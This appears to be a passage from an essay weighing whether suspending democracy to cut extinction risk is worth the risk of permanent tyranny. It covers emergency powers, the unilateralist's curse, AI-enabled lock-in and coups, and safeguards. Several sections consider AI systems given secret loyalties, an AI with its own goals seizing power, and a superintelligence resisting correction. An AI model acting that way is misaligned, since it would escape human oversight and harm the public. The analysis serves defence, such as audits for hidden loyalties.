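The benefits of emergency power may also be smaller than officials expect. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Earthquakes and floods are only weak evidence about engineered plagues, but the result is a reason not to assume that exceptional power would cut extinction risk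 from 10% to 7%. If it didn't reduce that risk at all, it would not be worth any chance of tyranny.

### Who decides that there is an emergency

Sumption accepts that a major war can justify temporary dictatorship, but he asks who gets to decide that some other danger is equally serious. He is responding to climate protesters who think they are already in such an emergency. He says that people who disagree about this need a way to settle it that they both accept. Without one, "all you are left with is a resort to force". He thinks people in a mature society accept the decisions of an agreed process even when they profoundly disagree with them.

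The officials could reply that the emergency statute is also an agreed procedure. But they would be using a power intended for floods and epidemics to override a decision made by both the voters and parliament, and their opponents could fairly say that they had abandoned the procedure in all but form. The next government could apply the statute just as broadly.

Sumption's argument is less convincing about how to deal with the danger itself. He doubts that voters will accept large cuts in consumption until a climate catastrophe is so close that everybody agrees on drastic measures. With a pathogen that could spread in weeks, that agreement might come too late. He also thinks it arrogant to claim to know the interests of people a million years from now. This is a fair objection to planning their lives, but we can easily guess that they would rather not die in a plague or live under a permanent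 dictator.

If each can act alone, even well-meaning officials with the same goal face what Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the member most optimistic about the action decides for all of them. The most optimistic estimate is usually too high, so the group will act too often even if its members are individually sensible and unselfish.

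Suppose that any of ten ministers could order an override that would in fact do harm, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly believing it would do good. A single minister would make this mistake 10% of the time. But if the ten make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the override needed six of the ten to agree, the chance would fall to roughly one in 7,000. (Real ministers would hear the same advisers and often make the same mistake together, so a majority rule would help less than this.)

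Requiring agreement can also be too strict, because it lets the most pessimistic minister decide for everyone. If an override would do good, and each of ten ministers has a 90% chance of seeing that, a rule that all ten must agree would block it about 65% of the time.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should tend to do what the group would choose, for example by sharing their evidence or taking a vote. A minister who alone wants an override should wonder why nobody else does. But she has less reason to doubt herself if the voters rejected the closures because they want the treatments, since that is a difference in values, not evidence that she has misjudged the danger.

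The unilateralist's curse also applies to laboratories. If a hundred laboratories can each decide whether an experiment is safe, the one most confident of its safety exposes everyone to the risk. The same is true of companies deciding whether to release an AI model. The curse therefore supports collective control over dangerous technology as strongly as collective control over emergencies, so it isn't a general argument for leaving people alone.

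### How AI might change the chance of tyranny

So far no dictatorship has been permanent. Dictators die, their heirs disagree with them, and their soldiers or subjects sometimes stop obeying. If AI removed these limits, an estimate of *t* based on the historical record could be much too low.

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) points out that states have existed for about five thousand years and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Social trends that last a couple of centuries can easily reverse. Europeans took up large-scale witch-hunting in the sixteenth century, for example, and had mostly given it up by the early eighteenth. But Christianity and Islam have kept their following for well over a thousand years. A commenter reasonably objected that Garfinkel hadn't counted how many two-century trends lasted and how many didn't.

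Garfinkel also gives an economic explanation for democracy's rise, based on Acemoglu and Robinson's work. In farming societies, elites owned land, which the poor could seize and divide. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners benefit from an educated workforce, so industrial elites had less to fear from voters. Refusing the vote was also riskier, because workers lived together in cities, could strike and served in mass armies. He thinks automation would undo much of this. Strikes would be pointless, machines could put down protests, and most people would live on welfare payments that did nothing for the owners of the machines.

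Garfinkel estimated a chance of about four in five that a substantially smaller proportion of people will live under democracy in a thousand years than today, assuming that at least a million people still exist then and largely govern themselves. He warned that the estimate wasn't rigorous. He doesn't assume that people without democracy would be miserable, since daily life is tolerable for many people under dictatorships now. If daily life were also tolerable for many people under a permanent dictatorship, *k* might be well above 20%, and the limit on *t* would rise.

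In the model, pessimism about democracy makes suspending it less attractive, even though there would be less to lose. If democracy had a 50% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny anyway, suspension could add only about 2.4 percentage points to that chance before it did more harm than good, instead of 4. The limit is lower because preventing extinction is worth less when half of the futures it saves would be tyrannies.

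Garfinkel gives reasons why elites might stop supporting democracy. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme version as a possible but unlikely outcome. In this scenario, a few companies control much of the world's thinking labour and merge into the security services. Elites no longer need other people as workers or soldiers and may eventually see no reason for them to exist. Carvalho says that rule by an AI-owning elite may not be much better than AI destroying humanity, which implies a *k* close to zero. The two catastrophes would also overlap in this case, because a tyranny that didn't need its subjects could kill them.

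Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could make such a regime last indefinitely. Human institutions drift because each generation interprets its instructions differently. An institution run by AI could store copies of a detailed record of its goals in many places, compare them and repair any errors. It could also keep AI systems that understood the original goals and never aged. They concluded that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps much longer.

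Goldstein and Salib object more to the politics than to the engineering. They ask why people in a pluralist society would agree to create a dominant institution when democracy promises each group that no other group will dominate it permanently. Groups with different values can already bind themselves through contracts, laws and elections, though less tightly and for shorter periods than if they used AI to make a bargain unbreakable. Goldstein and Salib doubt that these groups would want anything much stronger.

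This is a strong objection to the idea that a healthy democracy would drift into lock-in by agreement. It does not support suspending democracy, because suspension would remove the elections and the separation of powers that Goldstein and Salib rely on to prevent dominance. Even if AI posed little threat to democracies that kept holding elections, it could make a temporary dictatorship much harder to end.

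Somebody might also seize power without anyone's agreement. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group take over a country, because doing so would no longer require many people's help. They emphasise three dangers. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Developers might give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else could detect. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI systems that are extremely good at cyberattacks, weapons design or strategy.

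Stopping a misuse of exceptional power can depend on people who might refuse orders. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff blocked the doors, many of the soldiers were visibly reluctant to use force, and 190 legislators got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. If he had sent machines that followed his orders exactly, they might have cleared the building before the vote.

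A coup of this kind could also raise the risk of extinction. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that people who seize power with AI have to trust it with the task and can't easily use other humans to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power for itself. Emergency rulers who suspended democracy to reduce the danger from AI could increase that danger in much the same way if they relied on AI to govern without public support.

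On a still more pessimistic view, superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, no matter who built it and even if it did exactly what its operators wanted. Suppose a military research agency built the first one, and the head of the programme decided to take over the country. The superintelligence could defeat any troops the president sent, and Congress would have even less power to stop it. Democracy could then survive only if the person in control allowed it to.

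This conclusion depends on one superintelligence being far stronger than everything else. If AI improved slowly and many groups controlled it, each new system might be too weak to overpower all the older ones together. But sharing control would also spread dangerous capabilities. The other way to avoid the conclusion is to build a superintelligence that refuses any order to violate people's liberties, including orders from its makers. They would have to get this right the first time, because a system that resisted every attempt to weaken its commitment to democracy would also resist attempts to correct a mistake in that commitment.

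Some people who fear tyranny are also uneasy about locking in democracy. They think it is the best system tried so far but hope somebody will eventually find a better one, which a permanent commitment would prevent people from adopting. Someone who values democracy only as a means should share this worry. Someone who thinks people owe one another an equal say may not want the option of giving that up, but she should still object to fixing one set of voting rules forever, because people in 2026 have no better claim to rule the people of 3026 than a dictator would.

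### Time limits, mandates, renewal and review

Safeguards can reduce *t*, but some also reduce the benefit of acting. The simplest is a time limit. The Roman Republic limited its emergency dictators to six months, and for centuries they gave up power on time, until Sulla and then Julius Caesar ignored the limit. When power expires automatically, rulers who want to stay have to break the law openly. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* points out that Hungary's parliament set no end date when it let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree in March 2020. But a fixed limit works badly for a danger that lasts, because a six-month closure would do almost nothing about a risk spread over ten years.

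A narrow mandate limits what rulers can do instead of how long they can do it. Officials who may close laboratories, but may not postpone elections, censor newspapers or command soldiers, can't easily make their rule permanent. In the model, suppose a narrow mandate cuts extinction risk from 10% to 8% with a 0.1% chance of permanent tyranny. Its expected value is about 91.9% of *F*, compared with about 91.5% for a full suspension that cuts the risk to 7% with a 2% chance of tyranny. The narrow mandate is better even though it achieves only two-thirds of the reduction in risk. However, someone has to decide in advance what the emergency will require, and an unfamiliar danger may require powers that the mandate doesn't include.

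Legislative renewal lets a power last as long as elected politicians still think it necessary. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last at most three months, and any after the first needs a 60% majority. In the United States, by contrast, the president can renew an emergency alone, and Congress generally needs a veto-proof majority to end one. The national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 45 years later.

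If parliament had to renew the emergency measures, the officials couldn't keep the laboratories closed, because parliament opposed closing them. The safeguard is meant to work this way, so renewal helps most when politicians support the measures and only need to act quickly. It can't both make an override safe and keep it in force when a majority opposes it.

The evidence on how strict these procedures should be is mixed. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that basic human rights suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare. Yet *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, which classifies 115 of 853 declarations as unconstitutional, finds that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. Perhaps governments sometimes ignore difficult procedures. If so, requiring an extra vote could make some emergencies unconstitutional without preventing them,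 although the abuse would at least be easier to recognise.

Courts can enforce the limits that the other safeguards set. Judges are well qualified to decide whether a statute about epidemics covers a laboratory. They are less able to judge whether the risk is one in a thousand, and in wartime they often defer to ministers. In 1941, for example, Britain's highest court declined to examine whether the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds for detaining a man without trial. Governments can also avoid review by never formally declaring an emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's president issued many orders on the government's initiative that together amounted to undeclared rule by executive decree.

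All these safeguards work only if somebody can make the rulers obey. A court order or an expired statute doesn't remove anyone from office unless officials and soldiers act on it. If a government replaced those people with AI, new safeguards would have to be in place before it took emergency powers, because afterwards it could block them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and share the most powerful capabilities among several institutions. A legislature could make these measures a condition of any emergency power, and let later legislatures revise them.
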